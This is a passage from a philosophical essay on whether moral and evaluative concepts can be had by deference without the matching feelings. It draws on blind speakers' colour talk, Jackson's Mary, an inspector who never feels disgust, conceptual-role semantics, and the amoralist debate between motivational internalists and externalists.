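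Blind speakers therefore know much more about colour than anyone could plausibly need in order to think about it. But a philosopher who believes that seeing red is part of the concept can accept all of these findings and reply that blind people know a great deal about colour without having the full concept. The experiments cannot refute her, because she and her opponents expect the same answers from blind participants.

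### Mary before and after she leaves her room

In Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment, Mary lacks only the experience of colour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, she learns all the physical truths, including those about colour vision, inside a black-and-white room. Then she leaves, sees a red tomato, and learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical, is false, since Mary knew every physical truth and still had something to learn.

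Many physicalists reply that Mary only acquires a new concept of a fact she already knew, just as the cook in Chicago had two concepts of one vegetable. For this reply to work, the new concept must be one that Mary could not have had in her room, however much she read. Philosophers call a concept of an experience "phenomenal" if only someone who has had the experience can possess it. Jackson's opponents thus came to rely on concepts that nobody can have by deference.

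Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, denies that any such concepts exist, on the kind of grounds that led Burge to social externalism. To apply those grounds to Mary, suppose that in her room she comes to believe that seeing red is like hearing a trumpet. A sighted colleague telephones and tells her that it is not. Mary gives up her belief, as Bert gave up his about his thigh, and it is natural to say that she had been wrong about the experience of seeing red. If so, she was already thinking about that experience.

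Few philosophers would deny that Mary can think about red, the colour of tomatoes, while still in her room. Ball makes the bolder claim that Mary can also have the concept of *the experience of seeing red*, and that it is the same concept sighted people have. When she sees the tomato and thinks "so this is what it's like to see red", she seems to be answering a question she had already asked herself, and she needed the concept to ask it. Ball concludes that both the physicalist reply and Jackson's argument fail, since he thinks each depends on phenomenal concepts.

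Michael Tye, who had earlier defended phenomenal concepts, came to the same conclusion in 2009. He explained the change in Mary by saying that she becomes acquainted with the colour, somewhat as a person who has read every guidebook to Rome becomes acquainted with the city by going there. On Tye's view, acquaintance is knowledge of a thing and requires neither a new fact nor a new concept. This would help a defender of deference, because the affectless judge could then lack acquaintance with guilt and still have every moral concept.

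### One word, two concepts

A natural reply to Ball is that "the experience of seeing red" expresses two concepts. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, David Chalmers considers someone who looks at a red apple and attends to what the experience is like. She can think of its quality in several ways. One uses the concept that the public phrase "red experience" expresses, which Mary could have by deference. Another uses a concept formed by attending to the quality itself, which Mary can't form until she has seen something red. On this view, Ball has shown only that the public concept doesn't require experience.

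Ball thinks this reply has drawbacks, the most obvious of which concerns disagreement. If the colleague on the telephone is using a concept that comes from her own experience, she and Mary don't contradict each other in the straightforward way that Bert and his doctor do. The defender of two concepts can answer that the colleague also has the public concept, and that the two women disagree using that one. But then the public concept explains how people talk, correct each other and change their minds about colour experience, leaving very little for the private one to explain.

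The view that Mary gains no new concept must still explain her surprise, but the surprise may not require a new concept. A rheumatologist might develop arthritis after thirty years of treating it and think, "so this is what they were complaining about". She has learned something, but hardly anyone would say that she had lacked the concept of arthritis, or that she now has two. Defenders of phenomenal concepts will reply that pain is only a symptom of arthritis, whereas an experience is nothing more than what it is like to have it. This is a fair answer, and the two-concepts reply survives, though it has a drawback.

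A sentimentalist could make the same reply about moral concepts and say that "wrong" expresses one concept that anybody can pick up from the community and another that requires feeling. The affectless judge would then have the public concept. If people use that concept when they argue, promise and complain, she could mean what everyone else means in moral conversation. The sentimentalist would have to add that the concept requiring feeling is the truly moral one, and it is hard to see why, if the public concept is the one people share.

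### Possessing a concept and mastering it

In *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, Torin Alter grants for the sake of argument that Mary can have the concept of seeing red by deference while still in her room, but he denies that this helps the physicalist. Bert has the concept of arthritis without having mastered it, and Mary may be in the same position with her concept. Jackson's argument then needs only a modest revision, which is to claim that Mary cannot master the concept from her black-and-white books.

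Gabriel Rabin also appeals to mastery, but to undermine Jackson's argument. Someone who doesn't know what a bachelor is can't work out from the fact that Ursula is a woman that she isn't a bachelor. That doesn't show that her not being a bachelor is a further fact beyond her being a woman. Likewise, if Mary can't work out what seeing red is like only because she hasn't mastered the concept, her failure isn't evidence against physicalism.

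In his reply to Alter, *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, Ball argues that no appeal to mastery will save the knowledge argument. One problem is that there may be more than one kind of mastery. The rheumatologist had one kind of mastery of arthritis before she ever ached. A patient who has ached for thirty years may have another, and neither obviously understands the disease better. If different concepts require different abilities, and a single concept requires several, the claim that Mary lacks mastery doesn't specify which abilities she lacks.

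The idea that someone can master one part of a concept and not another is useful for understanding blind speakers. Marmor distinguishes several things a person knows when she knows the meaning of a word, including how it relates to others in its family, how grammar allows it to be used, and which things in the world it applies to. She finds little reason to suspect that people blind from birth are deficient in anything but the last. They know that turquoise lies between green and blue, but they have to defer to others about which things are turquoise, and they could not point to one if they suddenly gained their sight.

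The argument that a machine could have moral concepts requires only that it possess them, so the case of Mary supports the argument even if Alter is right that she hasn't mastered the concept. On his view, though, deferring to a sighted friend may let someone who has never seen think about red, but it does not give her the friend's ability to recognise the colour. Likewise, if mastering "wrong" includes being ready to feel guilt, deferring to people who feel guilt is not enough to master it.

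### Smith's reliable blind speaker

Marmor's students knew how colours are related but couldn't tell on their own which things were red. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith imagines someone who can. She has been blind from birth, but a machine lets her feel through her skin what kind of light an object's surface reflects. She therefore applies colour words to the right things, guided by the same surface properties as sighted people. Does she have colour concepts, and has she mastered the words?

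Some philosophers think that a person who has never seen colour, but who uses colour words as accurately as anyone, has mastered those words. Others think that mastery also requires being able to have the right visual experiences, so she can't have mastered them. Smith argues that her accuracy cannot settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about whether accuracy is enough, and citing it as proof of mastery assumes that it is.

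He then applies this to a person who correctly identifies wrong acts but is entirely unmoved by her own verdicts. Externalists about motivation cite her accuracy as evidence that she is making real moral judgments. Internalists reply that a disposition to be moved is part of mastering moral words, just as visual experience may be part of mastering colour words. As with colour words, her reliable use of moral words does not settle whether she has mastered them.

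Smith is right that the two disputes have the same structure. But he treats having a colour concept and mastering a colour word more or less as one question, and the debate about Mary gives reason to separate them. Perhaps his blind speaker has the concept but has not mastered it. This middle position is easy to accept for colour, but the moral version is harder for an internalist, who holds that sincere moral judgments necessarily motivate. People can make judgments with any concept they possess, even one they have not mastered. So if she allows that the unmoved person possesses the concept of wrongness, she must either explain why that person's verdicts are not moral judgments or limit her thesis to people who have mastered the word.

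### How far colour resembles morality

A blind woman who wants to know whether her shirt is red can ask almost anyone. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, explains why. On a common philosophical account, a thing is red if it looks red to perceivers in normal conditions, which require only decent light and ordinary eyesight. Smith offers a parallel account of rightness, on which an act is right if fully rational agents would want people to do it in the circumstances, but nobody can consult a fully rational agent to find out whether an act is right.

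Jaffro adds that people must already rely on moral views to say what such agents would want. For example, a man who hates his neighbour's garden dwarfs might wonder whether to tell him. An ideal agent might want him to keep quiet because the neighbour has a right to his dwarfs, because the neighbour would be hurt, or because the two have to go on living side by side. The man must weigh considerations like these to decide what the ideal agent would want, whereas he can see a shirt's colour in good light without weighing anything similar.

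Even sighted people don't agree perfectly about colours. *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation* reports that people with normal vision choose wavelengths anywhere from 490 to 555 nanometres as pure green, the green with no trace of blue or yellow. Some people's pure green is therefore other people's pure blue or pure yellow. They disagree about exactly where a shade lies, but none of them would call a ripe tomato green.

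People can disagree more deeply about moral value than about colour. Benjamin De Mesel observes in *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value* that a person with normal sight can confuse red with pink but not white with black, whereas an ordinary person can mistake a good act for a bad one. She can also try to see the act differently and sometimes succeed, but no effort will make a white table look black. De Mesel thinks seeing emotion in a face is a closer parallel to seeing moral value. Someone may mistake tears of joy for tears of grief, then see the face differently when a friend tells her to look again.

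The experiments with blind speakers suggest that deference depends less on agreement about instances than one might expect. Deference seems harder in morality because the affectless judge will get conflicting answers from the people she asks. But nearly all sighted people agreed that bananas are yellow, and half of the blind participants still hadn't learned this. Blind people had a better grasp of how colours are related to one another and why things have the colours they do. People whose moral verdicts differ also agree on a good deal about how moral ideas are related. Those who disagree about eating meat mostly agree that harming someone on purpose is worse than doing so by accident, and that a wrongdoer owes an apology or an excuse. A judge without moral feelings could learn all this from conversation, much as Marmor's students learned about colours.

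They could not tell without help which things were red, but she can see for herself that one child is hurting another, and could apply "wrong" to much of what other people apply it to.

But the feelings the judge lacks may be harder to replace than sight. A blind woman can learn what colour a shirt is from a friend or from Smith's machine. The judge could rely on other people's feelings in the same way if guilt and anger only alerted people to wrongdoing, but sentimentalists usually think they do more. On their view, a person who takes her own act to be wrong is ready to feel guilty about it, or at least thinks that guilt would be fitting. Believing that a shirt is red has no such consequence, and the blind woman who takes her friend's word for it believes just what the friend believes.

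## Calling things disgusting without ever feeling disgust

Suppose a restaurant inspector has never felt disgust. She writes "disgusting" in her reports on mouldy larders and blocked grease traps, and her colleagues, who do feel disgust, rarely disagree. Like the blind woman who talks about red, she lacks a response that other people have, but the response she lacks is an emotion, which makes her more like the affectless judge. The word she uses also contains the emotion's name, so if feeling is part of any evaluative concept, it should be part of this one.

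The nearest real cases are people who lost some of their disgust through illness. Bower's *Man's brain incurs disgusting loss* describes NK, a 25-year-old man whose stroke damaged two brain areas, the insula and the putamen. Andrew Calder's team in Cambridge compared him with 20 healthy adults. NK could usually recognise anger or fear in a face, but he often failed to recognise disgust, and he didn't recognise the sound of retching. He also reported much less disgust than the others at the thought of eating chocolate shaped like faeces. Yet he knew that a picture of a filthy toilet disgusts people, and the researchers say he still understands the concept of disgust.

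NK is an imperfect stand-in for the inspector, because he still felt some disgust and presumably remembered feeling more. The evidence from other patients is mixed. *Disgust and Huntington's disease* (2007) compared 14 healthy people with 14 who had Huntington's, an inherited disease that damages the putamen and nearby structures early on. The patients could still handle the verbal side of disgust, but they knew less about what triggers it. Holtmann, Bruchmann and colleagues (2020), in *Lateralized Deficits of Disgust Processing After Insula-Basal Ganglia Damage*, call the findings from single patients disparate, and one person with damage much like NK's, but on the right side of the brain, had no trouble with disgust. So it is unclear how much knowledge of what is disgusting depends on feeling disgust. Even if the inspector knew everything NK knows, a sentimentalist could still say that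 she lacks the concept.

### "Disgusting" and "fitting object of disgust"

According to D'Arms and Jacobson's formula, to think a larder disgusting is to think that disgust is a fitting response to it. This could mean that "disgusting" and "fitting object of disgust" express the same concept. Oliver-Skuse (2018), who defends a conceptual-role version of sentimentalism, denies that they do. The test that separated courgettes from zucchini supports him, because nobody learns anything from "disgusting things are disgusting", whereas "disgusting things are fitting objects of disgust" is a philosophical thesis that plenty of people who find things disgusting have never considered.

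A sentimentalist can give up the identity and still tie the concept to the emotion. On a conceptual-role account, the steps a thinker takes to and from the concept need not add up to a definition. Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, explains when they do. If knowledge were simply justified true belief, a person who had mastered the concept would move from "she knows it" to "it is true", "she believes it" and "she is justified", and from those three together back to "she knows it". That person would implicitly know a definition. But no such definition follows if some of the steps start from an experience or end in a desire.

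Sinclair uses this to explain G. E. Moore's observation that, whatever definition of "good" someone proposes, one can still sensibly ask whether what fits it is good. "Disgusting" might resist definition for the same reason and still have disgust built into its role. The steps could go from believing that something is disgusting to feeling disgust, or from the feeling to the belief.

### From the belief to the emotion

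Neo-sentimentalist views explain evaluative concepts through the emotions that things merit. According to the output version, someone has the concept of the disgusting only if believing that something is disgusting makes disgust at it seem merited to her.

Oliver-Skuse points out that this requirement causes trouble with children. A four-year-old can think the skin on hot milk is disgusting without having any view about which emotions milk merits. A defender might say that disgust can seem merited to a child who has no concept of merit. Perhaps, for a four-year-old, disgust seeming merited amounts only to being baffled that his sister drinks the milk. This reply is somewhat plausible, but it weakens the requirement so much that meeting it is hard to distinguish from simply feeling disgust.

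His other example is harder to answer. Emily is a stoic who thinks that no emotion is ever merited. She agrees with her neighbours that the blocked drain is disgusting, but she does not think it merits disgust. The output version seems to imply that she lacks the concept.

Its defender can say that disgust still *seems* merited to Emily, even though she judges that it isn't, as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. That may be true of a beginner, but suppose Emily has practised for thirty years and the impression of merit has faded. She can still tell a disgusting drain from one that is merely dirty, and argue the point with others. It is hard to believe that she has lost the concept. Deference also doesn't explain well how she kept it, since she disagrees with everyone else, as Burge's sofa theorist did.

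Requiring people to believe that guilt is fitting in order to have the concept of wrongness would have similar results. Someone might conclude from an argument against free will that guilt is never fitting, and still think that torture is wrong. Her conclusion may be mistaken, but it would be odd if she lost the concept of wrongness by reaching it. This helps the affectless judge only a little, because Emily has felt disgust. Her case shows that she can have the concept of the disgusting without believing that disgust is merited, but not that she could have it without ever having felt disgust.

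### From the emotion to the belief

The input version reverses the direction: a person has the concept only if feeling disgust at a thing makes it compelling for her to believe that the thing is disgusting. The four-year-old easily meets this condition. So does Emily, provided that drains still sometimes disgust her. Even the ancient Stoics allowed that a wise man can have such reactions, as when he turns pale in a storm at sea. Whether or not Emily thinks her disgust is justified, it inclines her to believe that the drain is disgusting.

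This resembles Peacocke's treatment of "red", with an emotion in place of a visual experience. A thinker can find a belief compelling and still resist it. A student nurse who feels disgust while dressing an ulcer may refuse to think of her patient as disgusting. She feels inclined to think it but rejects the thought, as she would if she learned that somebody had slipped her an emetic. Sinclair likewise allows that a thinker can have the disposition that goes with a concept even when something else stops her from acting on it.

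The input version implies different things about the inspector depending on how one reads its "if". Read as a plain conditional, it means that for any thing *x*, if she feels disgust at *x*, she finds it compelling to believe that *x* is disgusting. This condition is true of her because she never feels disgust at anything, so there is no *x* for which it fails.

But because the inspector never feels disgust, it is just as true that if she feels disgust at *x*, she finds it compelling to believe that *x* is delicious, or triangular. The same conditionals are true of the refrigerator in the kitchen she is inspecting, since it never feels disgust either. Passing the test in this trivial way cannot show that the inspector has the concept of the disgusting rather than some other concept, or that she has any concept at all, so the plain conditional is useless as a possession condition.

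The condition can instead require that she be able to feel disgust and that, when she does, the disgust make the belief compelling to her. The inspector does not meet this condition.

An intermediate reading might be that it matters only what she *would* think if she came to feel disgust. This reading at least isn't trivial. If her stomach turned for the first time in front of a mouldy larder, she might think "so this is what they meant", as Mary does when she sees the tomato, or she might assume she had food poisoning. Which she would think depends on how one imagines her gaining the capacity for disgust. If she would make the right connection only because her colleagues had once told her what disgust is like, her competence already comes partly from them.

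The condition must be read as requiring the capacity for disgust, because the theory's central idea is that disgust leads people from the things around them to the belief that some of them are disgusting. If the capacity is optional, nothing in the condition connects the inspector's word with larders. So on the input version, she does not fully grasp the concept.

One version of the theory might allow that the inspector has the concept. Sinclair distinguishes accounts that define a conceptual role by what thinkers tend to do from accounts that define it by what one state of mind rationally commits them to. On the second kind of account, disgust at a thing might commit a person to believing it disgusting, other things being equal. The inspector could be subject to that rule even though she never feels the disgust that would trigger it, much as someone who never goes to sea is subject to the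 rules about which ship must give way.

But the inspector also trivially satisfies a rule that links disgust with "delicious", since she has never broken that one either, so something else must determine which rule governs her word "disgusting". The obvious answer is that her word takes its rule from the people she learned it from, which means she has the rule by deference. Chrisman, in *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics*, notes that every conceptual-role theory must decide whether roles belong primarily to individuals or to linguistic communities. He thinks the choice makes little difference to the main options in metaethics, but it makes a large difference in the inspector's case, because if the role belongs to her community, her word may already have it.

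### What deference gives the inspector

Peacocke's conditions for having *red* by deference apply fairly easily to *disgusting*. The inspector sincerely says that larders are disgusting. She knows that calling something disgusting criticises it for a quality that makes people recoil. She also accepts correction. She once wrote that a chipped mug was disgusting, but crossed it out when a colleague told her it was only shabby. Bert accepted his doctor's correction in the same way. If he could think about arthritis before he understood it, it is hard to see why she can't think that a larder is disgusting.

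Sinclair's account rules this out because he treats possessing a concept as mastering its role. That looks too strong in general, since Bert had the concept of arthritis without having mastered it. Sinclair also argues from charity in interpretation that we cannot credit someone with the concept of grass if she has no disposition at all to reason sensibly with it. This is plausible, but the inspector has many such dispositions with the concept of the disgusting. She infers that disgusting food should not reach a table and that a little of it can spoil a whole pot. She lacks only one of the concept's many connections, the one to feeling disgust, so charity counts in favour of crediting her with the concept. It seems better to keep the emotional condition for mastery and accept a lower standard for merely using the concept, which deference can help her meet.

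She can think about whether something is disgusting, and not only about whether other people call it disgusting. For example, she can say that the larder would still be disgusting if nobody had ever coined the word, as Bert could about his arthritis. It is much harder to say whether the larder would be disgusting if no creature had ever been capable of disgust, but it is equally hard for her colleagues.

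Deference helps the inspector less than it helped Bert, who no longer needed his doctor after one correction. Her colleagues can give her verdicts and rules of thumb, but when a chef invents a dish unlike any she has come across, she has to ask them again or predict how they would react.

### Thinking of the same property with a different concept

Oliver-Skuse allows that other creatures might have a different concept of the property that humans think of as disgustingness. For example, there might be creatures who never feel sick, but whose skin prickles with cold near slime and rot, and who have a word for whatever deserves that reaction. If their word refers to the same property as "disgusting", a human visitor could discover this, just as the cook in Chicago discovered that zucchini are courgettes.

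So a sentimentalist who insists that the human concept requires human disgust can still accept that the inspector can think about disgustingness. Her reports would be true or false for the same reasons as her colleagues' reports. If she called a larder disgusting and the restaurant's owner said it wasn't, they could not both be right. The drawback is that the owner would not be denying quite the same thought that she was affirming, and each might have to learn that the other's word stands for the same thing as their own.

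A machine in her position would have thoughts about wrongness without having the concept of wrongness that people have. That is less than the argument for moral concepts in machines was meant to establish, though it might be enough for many practical purposes. The inspector also still depends on deference. The prickle connects the creatures' concept with slime and rot, but she has no such response, so her concept needs other people's disgust to connect it with the property. However, deference now only has to give her word the right reference.

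### The scope problem for "good" and "wrong"

The emotion that goes with "disgusting" is obvious, but no single emotion goes with "good". A good knife gives satisfaction, a good joke amuses, and a good friend inspires affection. "Wrong" applies to fewer kinds of things, but people feel guilt at their own wrongs and anger at other people's, and some wrongs mostly cause horror or contempt. Thick concepts, such as cruelty, both describe and evaluate. The scope problem is that "good" and "wrong" are thin concepts, which mostly evaluate, so it is difficult to make any particular feeling part of them.

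The input version runs into this problem with anger. People get furious with printers without being at all inclined to believe that the printer has done wrong. The sentimentalist could restrict the condition to moral anger, but if moral anger is just anger at something one takes to be wrong, the condition relies on the concept it was meant to explain. If the condition lists several emotions, the sentimentalist also has to say how many of them a person needs. Someone who gets angry at liars but never feels guilty about her own lies would meet part of the condition, and it is unclear whether that should count as mastery.

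Nye ties wrongness to a single feeling of obligation, which would solve the scope problem for "wrong" but not for "good". But Nye offers this as an analysis, so it also has to pass the test that "fitting object of disgust" failed. People can apparently think an act is wrong and still wonder whether any feeling about it is fitting.

Ralph Wedgwood avoids the problem by leaving emotions out. In *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001), he proposed that the meaning of a moral term lies in its role in practical reasoning. His example is the thought that one course of action is, all things considered, better for me to do than another. As Sinclair states the rule, accepting this thought commits me to a conditional intention to do the better thing if I do either. "Commits" means that if the thought is rational, so is the intention. For example, if it is rational for me to believe that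 visiting my sister this weekend is better than staying at home to paint the fence, it is also rational to intend to visit her if I do one or the other. Chrisman explains that Wedgwood treats "ought" in a similar way in his 2007 book. Believing that something ought to be so, in the sense relevant to deciding what to do, commits a person to planning for it to be so.

People can have preferences and plans about knives as easily as about friendships, so the scope problem disappears. Wedgwood's rules also require no moral feelings, so someone who had never felt guilt could follow them perfectly, as long as she could form preferences and make plans.

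Sinclair argues that some link of this kind is indispensable. He sorts conceptual-role theories of moral concepts into eight types by asking whether the roles involve anything outside the head, whether they are normative, and whether they connect moral thoughts only with other beliefs or also with desire-like states, such as intentions and approval. He rejects the four types that include only beliefs. He notes that someone who is told an action is unpleasant can rationally ask "So what?", but she can't rationally respond with the same indifference when told it is wrong. A theory that connects "wrong" only with other beliefs can't explain this difference. The argument persuades only people who already accept some form of internalism, as Sinclair more or less concedes when he says that a conceptual-role theory could equally well accommodate the falsehood of internalism.

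Even if he is right, a desire-like state need not be an emotion. Chrisman sketches a role for "wrong" in the spirit of Simon Blackburn, who thinks moral language mainly expresses practical attitudes. This role includes a step from believing that something causes unnecessary suffering to believing that it is wrong, and steps from there to intending not to do it and preferring that others not do it. It does not include guilt or anger, so an affectless judge who had these intentions and preferences could apparently take every step herself, without needing to defer.

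Wedgwood's rules go from belief to intention, so cases like Emily's can be raised against them. Väyrynen (2022), in *Practical Commitment in Normative Discourse*, gives the example "I ought to finish grading. I have absolutely no intention to do so, though." To many people, the speaker seems to be making a mistake about what to do rather than misunderstanding "ought". Wedgwood can reply that a person can be committed to an intention she fails to form. Another of Väyrynen's examples is harder for Wedgwood to answer. In a conversation about capitalist world views, someone says that one ought to put profit before fairness, and then asks whether that is really the thing to do. She uses "ought" literally and sincerely without committing herself to anything. Väyrynen concludes that even if some concepts essentially have a practical role, that role probably isn't part of the meaning of the ordinary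 words we use to express them.

That is awkward for deference, because deference works through words. Väyrynen notes that a person can use "right" for a concept with no practical role, such as the concept of what is right according to her parish priest. If the word's meaning allows this, a newcomer can mean what other people mean by "right" without having acquired their practical concept.

### What is left if "better" names no property

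Wedgwood also claims that the practical role of "better" determines what the word stands for. On his view, it stands for the relation that holds between two actions exactly when it is correct to prefer one to the other. The idea comes from Peacocke's account of "and". Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, object that the practical role is far too little to determine what the word stands for. Someone could form all the right intentions on the basis of her judgments about what is better, even if those judgments corresponded to nothing in the world. The dispute has continued over the realism that Matti Eklund describes, on which reality itself favours some ways of valuing over others. Schroeter and Schroeter (2021) examine his claim that such realists must hold that a term's role in practical reasoning fixes its reference.

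Sinclair sides with the Schroeters against Wedgwood and concludes that moral concepts do not refer to real properties. He thinks their connection with motivation is what distinguishes them. He allows that "good" is true of good things, but only in the undemanding sense in which any predicate is true of whatever it applies to.

If Sinclair is right, the inspector is a poor model for someone who lacks the practical role of "better". An inspector who feels no disgust can still use "disgusting" to refer to a property of larders, because other people's disgust can help her reach it. But Sinclair thinks that without the link to preference and intention, there is no property for "better" to refer to, so other people can't connect her with one. Wedgwood thinks there is a real relation of being better, so he can allow that a person might refer to it through others even if her own judgments never moved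 her.

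## Moral judges who are not moved by their own judgments

A man agrees that he ought to visit his dying uncle. He isn't depressed, he has the afternoon free, and he can explain as well as any of his relatives why it would be wrong to stay away. But he has no inclination to go. Philosophers call someone like this an amoralist, and David Brink, in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), used such a person to argue against motivational internalism. If the man's judgment is sincere and doesn't move him at all, sincere moral judgments don't necessarily motivate.

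Philosophers who deny that the amoralist really thinks it wrong to stay away will usually say something similar about the affectless judge. Both use the word "wrong" much as other people do, but the amoralist lacks the motive that usually goes with it, and the affectless judge lacks the feelings.

Brink had another reason to want the amoralist to be possible. Tenenbaum's *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge* explains that externalism attracts philosophers who think moral properties are natural properties, which people can know about much as they know about physical or chemical ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the belief that an antibiotic will cure an infection doesn't by itself move anyone to take it. If wrongness is also a natural property, the belief that an act is wrong might not by itself move anyone to avoid it.

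### Judging in inverted commas

R. M. Hare had already given an account of such people in *The Language of Morals* (1952). On his view, someone who sincerely judges that he ought to go thereby accepts an instruction to himself to go. If the man doesn't accept it, he is using "ought" in inverted commas, and means only that generally accepted standards require a visit. He might also be reporting a feeling, such as discomfort left by his upbringing, but Hare didn't count that as a value judgment either.

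Brink replied that an amoralist can take a demand to be a genuine moral demand, not a conventional one. Suppose the man's relatives all think it is fine to leave the uncle to the nurses. He thinks they are wrong, but he still doesn't go. He can't mean that other people call staying away wrong, because they don't. Bert's belief about arthritis couldn't be translated in a similar way either.

Michael Smith, an internalist, holds that amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail" (quoted in Bromwich's *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*), not that they make some other kind of judgment. He thinks their accuracy with moral words can't refute him, just as his blind speaker's accuracy couldn't prove that she had mastered "red". This avoids Brink's objection but leaves unclear what the amoralist is thinking. The amoralist can give reasons for his view and argue about it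 with his cousins, which is hard to explain if he has only tried and failed to make a judgment.

Ordinary speakers seem to expect a moral judgment to come with some attitude. In *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, Soria-Ruiz and Franzén ran four studies of sentences such as "murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it", and they take the results as evidence that moral language is connected to speakers' practical attitudes. But the connection could come from what speakers imply in conversation rather than from moral thought itself. Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, holds that moral language expresses ordinary beliefs and that speakers only imply that they are motivated, as someone who says "my soup is cold" implies that she would like it hotter. A speaker's indifference would then surprise his listeners without showing that he doesn't believe what he says.

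### Whether correct sorting is enough

Bromwich defends the strictest form of internalism, which makes no exception even for depression. She imagines a friend who agrees, just before the polls close, that he morally ought to vote, and then says he is going home to bed because he doesn't see why this gives him any motive to vote. Most people would find him baffling.

Externalists reply with characters like Eugenie, whom Richard Joyce borrows from the Marquis de Sade. Eugenie has a careful moral upbringing before two libertines corrupt her. Afterwards she still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but what she calls good now repels her. Bromwich points out that Eugenie's correct use of these words is the evidence that she still understands them. That would be enough only if everyone who sorts cases correctly understands the concept. But Burge's sofa theorist reliably picks out sofas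 while denying that they are furniture for sitting on.

This is a good point about understanding, but Bromwich also assumes that a person makes a genuine moral judgment only if she understands its content. Burge's example counts against that assumption, because the sofa theorist's mistaken theory is still about sofas. If Eugenie is like him, she misunderstands wickedness but still judges acts wicked. Internalists can use the comparison to argue that amoralists don't fully grasp moral concepts, but defenders of deference can also use it to argue that amoralists have those concepts.

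Sigrún Svavarsdóttir gives an example closer to ordinary life. Patrick could help a victim of political persecution with almost no trouble or risk to himself. He agrees that he is morally obligated to help, but says he can't be bothered, and he shows no regret later. Svavarsdóttir argues that the burden of proof lies with internalists, because they rule out in advance the explanation that Patrick means what he says and doesn't care.

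Bromwich answers with Patrick's twin sister Patricia, who agrees that she has an obligation to help and then helps. This time, Bromwich argues, externalists rule out a possible explanation, that Patricia's judgment was bound to motivate her. But the two cases aren't quite parallel. If externalism denies only that *every* moral judgment must motivate, an externalist can accept that Patricia's judgment moved her without the help of any other desire.

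### Alice stops caring about fairness

Mark Greenberg's *Moral Concepts and Moral Motivation* (2009) describes a more thoughtful amoralist, Alice, a moral and political philosopher with libertarian leanings. She develops an elaborate theory on which liberty is the fundamental value and equality is not a value. While working out the theory's consequences, she begins to suspect that considerations of fairness are really considerations of equality, and she finds some arguments for this. She comes to doubt that fairness is a virtue or that it gives anyone a reason to act, and eventually she stops believing that it does.

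Alice thinks people should align their motives with their beliefs, and she is good at it. She loses any inclination to do things because they are fair, and unfairness no longer makes her resentful or indignant. But she can still recognise it. If her department gives all the early-morning classes to its newest lecturer, she will correctly say that this is unfair.

Sawyer concludes that Alice makes moral judgments that don't move her, and considers four ways in which an internalist might resist this conclusion.

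The internalist might say that Alice no longer has the concept of fairness. *Moral Responsibility for Concepts, Continued* states that merely having the concept of cruelty involves being disposed to judge that cruelty is somehow bad. If fairness is like cruelty, Alice fails the matching requirement, since she isn't disposed to judge that fairness is good. Sawyer finds it implausible that Alice has lost the concept. Alice still holds the same standard views about which rules and procedures are fair, and her theory seems to be a theory about fairness. If she had lost the concept, her conclusion would not be about the thing she used to care about, and she could hardly have changed her mind about it.

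Alternatively, Alice might now be judging only what other people call fair. Sawyer replies that Alice has changed her mind only about whether fairness has moral worth, not about what it is. Alice could also disagree with her whole department about whether the timetable is fair, as the man disagrees with his relatives about the uncle.

Alice is neither depressed nor exhausted, so neither condition can be hiding a motivation she still has. Her false theory explains her indifference, and Sawyer denies that a false theory is an interfering factor as depression is. Greenberg says only that Alice "apparently" loses her motivation, so one might suspect that a trace remains, like the unease of a lapsed Catholic who eats steak on Good Friday. Many people in Alice's position would probably feel something like that, but it is harder to believe that all of them must, however many years have passed.

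The remaining reply is that Alice's judgments about fairness are no longer *moral* judgments. Sawyer answers that fairness is a moral virtue, so judgments about what is fair are moral judgments, whoever makes them and whatever that person thinks of them. Requiring people to recognise their judgments as moral would demand more theoretical understanding of morality than most people have. Of the four answers, this one depends most on Alice being mistaken. If her theory were true, nobody's judgments about fairness would be moral judgments, and her indifference would not threaten internalism.

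Sawyer also distinguishes Alice from an amoralist who decides that morality has no rational authority. Alice can accept that moral judgments have full authority, but she is mistaken about which of her judgments are moral.

This leaves the internalist another way out. Fairness is a rather thick concept, whereas Bromwich states internalism as a thesis about the judgment that I morally *ought* to do something. Alice doesn't think she ought to campaign for a fairer timetable, and if she did, she would presumably have some motivation to do it. A test of internalism about "ought" or "wrong" needs someone who reaches Alice's conclusion about wrongness itself. He might decide, for example, that morality is a device for restraining the strong and gives nobody a reason to act. He still calls theft wrong but no longer minds it. The claim that he has changed his mind about whether wrongness matters,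 and not about what it is, is less convincing than the same claim about fairness, because a thin word like "wrong" conveys little besides the idea that something matters.

### Motivation and full grasp

Sawyer uses Alice to defend a compromise between internalism and externalism. She proposes that anyone who makes a sincere moral judgment and fully grasps the concepts in it necessarily has some motivation to act accordingly. On this view, the connection between moral concepts and motivation is not merely accidental, as internalists hold, but amoralists are still possible, as externalists hold, because people can make moral judgments with concepts they only partly grasp.

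The principle relies on a demanding idea of full grasp. Sawyer holds that people grasp a concept better as they learn more about the things it applies to. Someone who fully grasped the moral concepts would therefore fully understand morality, make only correct moral judgments, and be incapable of weakness of will. Sawyer accepts that people generally have only a partial grasp of any moral concept. On her view, a person who is unmoved by moral reasons lacks moral knowledge but isn't irrational.

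According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some virtue theorists think moral beliefs reliably move a person only when those beliefs are part of a complete conception of her situation and a wider understanding of how to live. These theorists attribute failures of motivation to failures of understanding.

Sawyer's principle helps a defender of deference because it places the affectless judge on the same scale as everyone else. But if nobody fully grasps a moral concept, no actual amoralist can be a counterexample to the principle, because one can always say, correctly, that an unmoved person's grasp is incomplete. In Alice's case, this diagnosis is informative because she has a false theory, which one can identify without looking at her motives.

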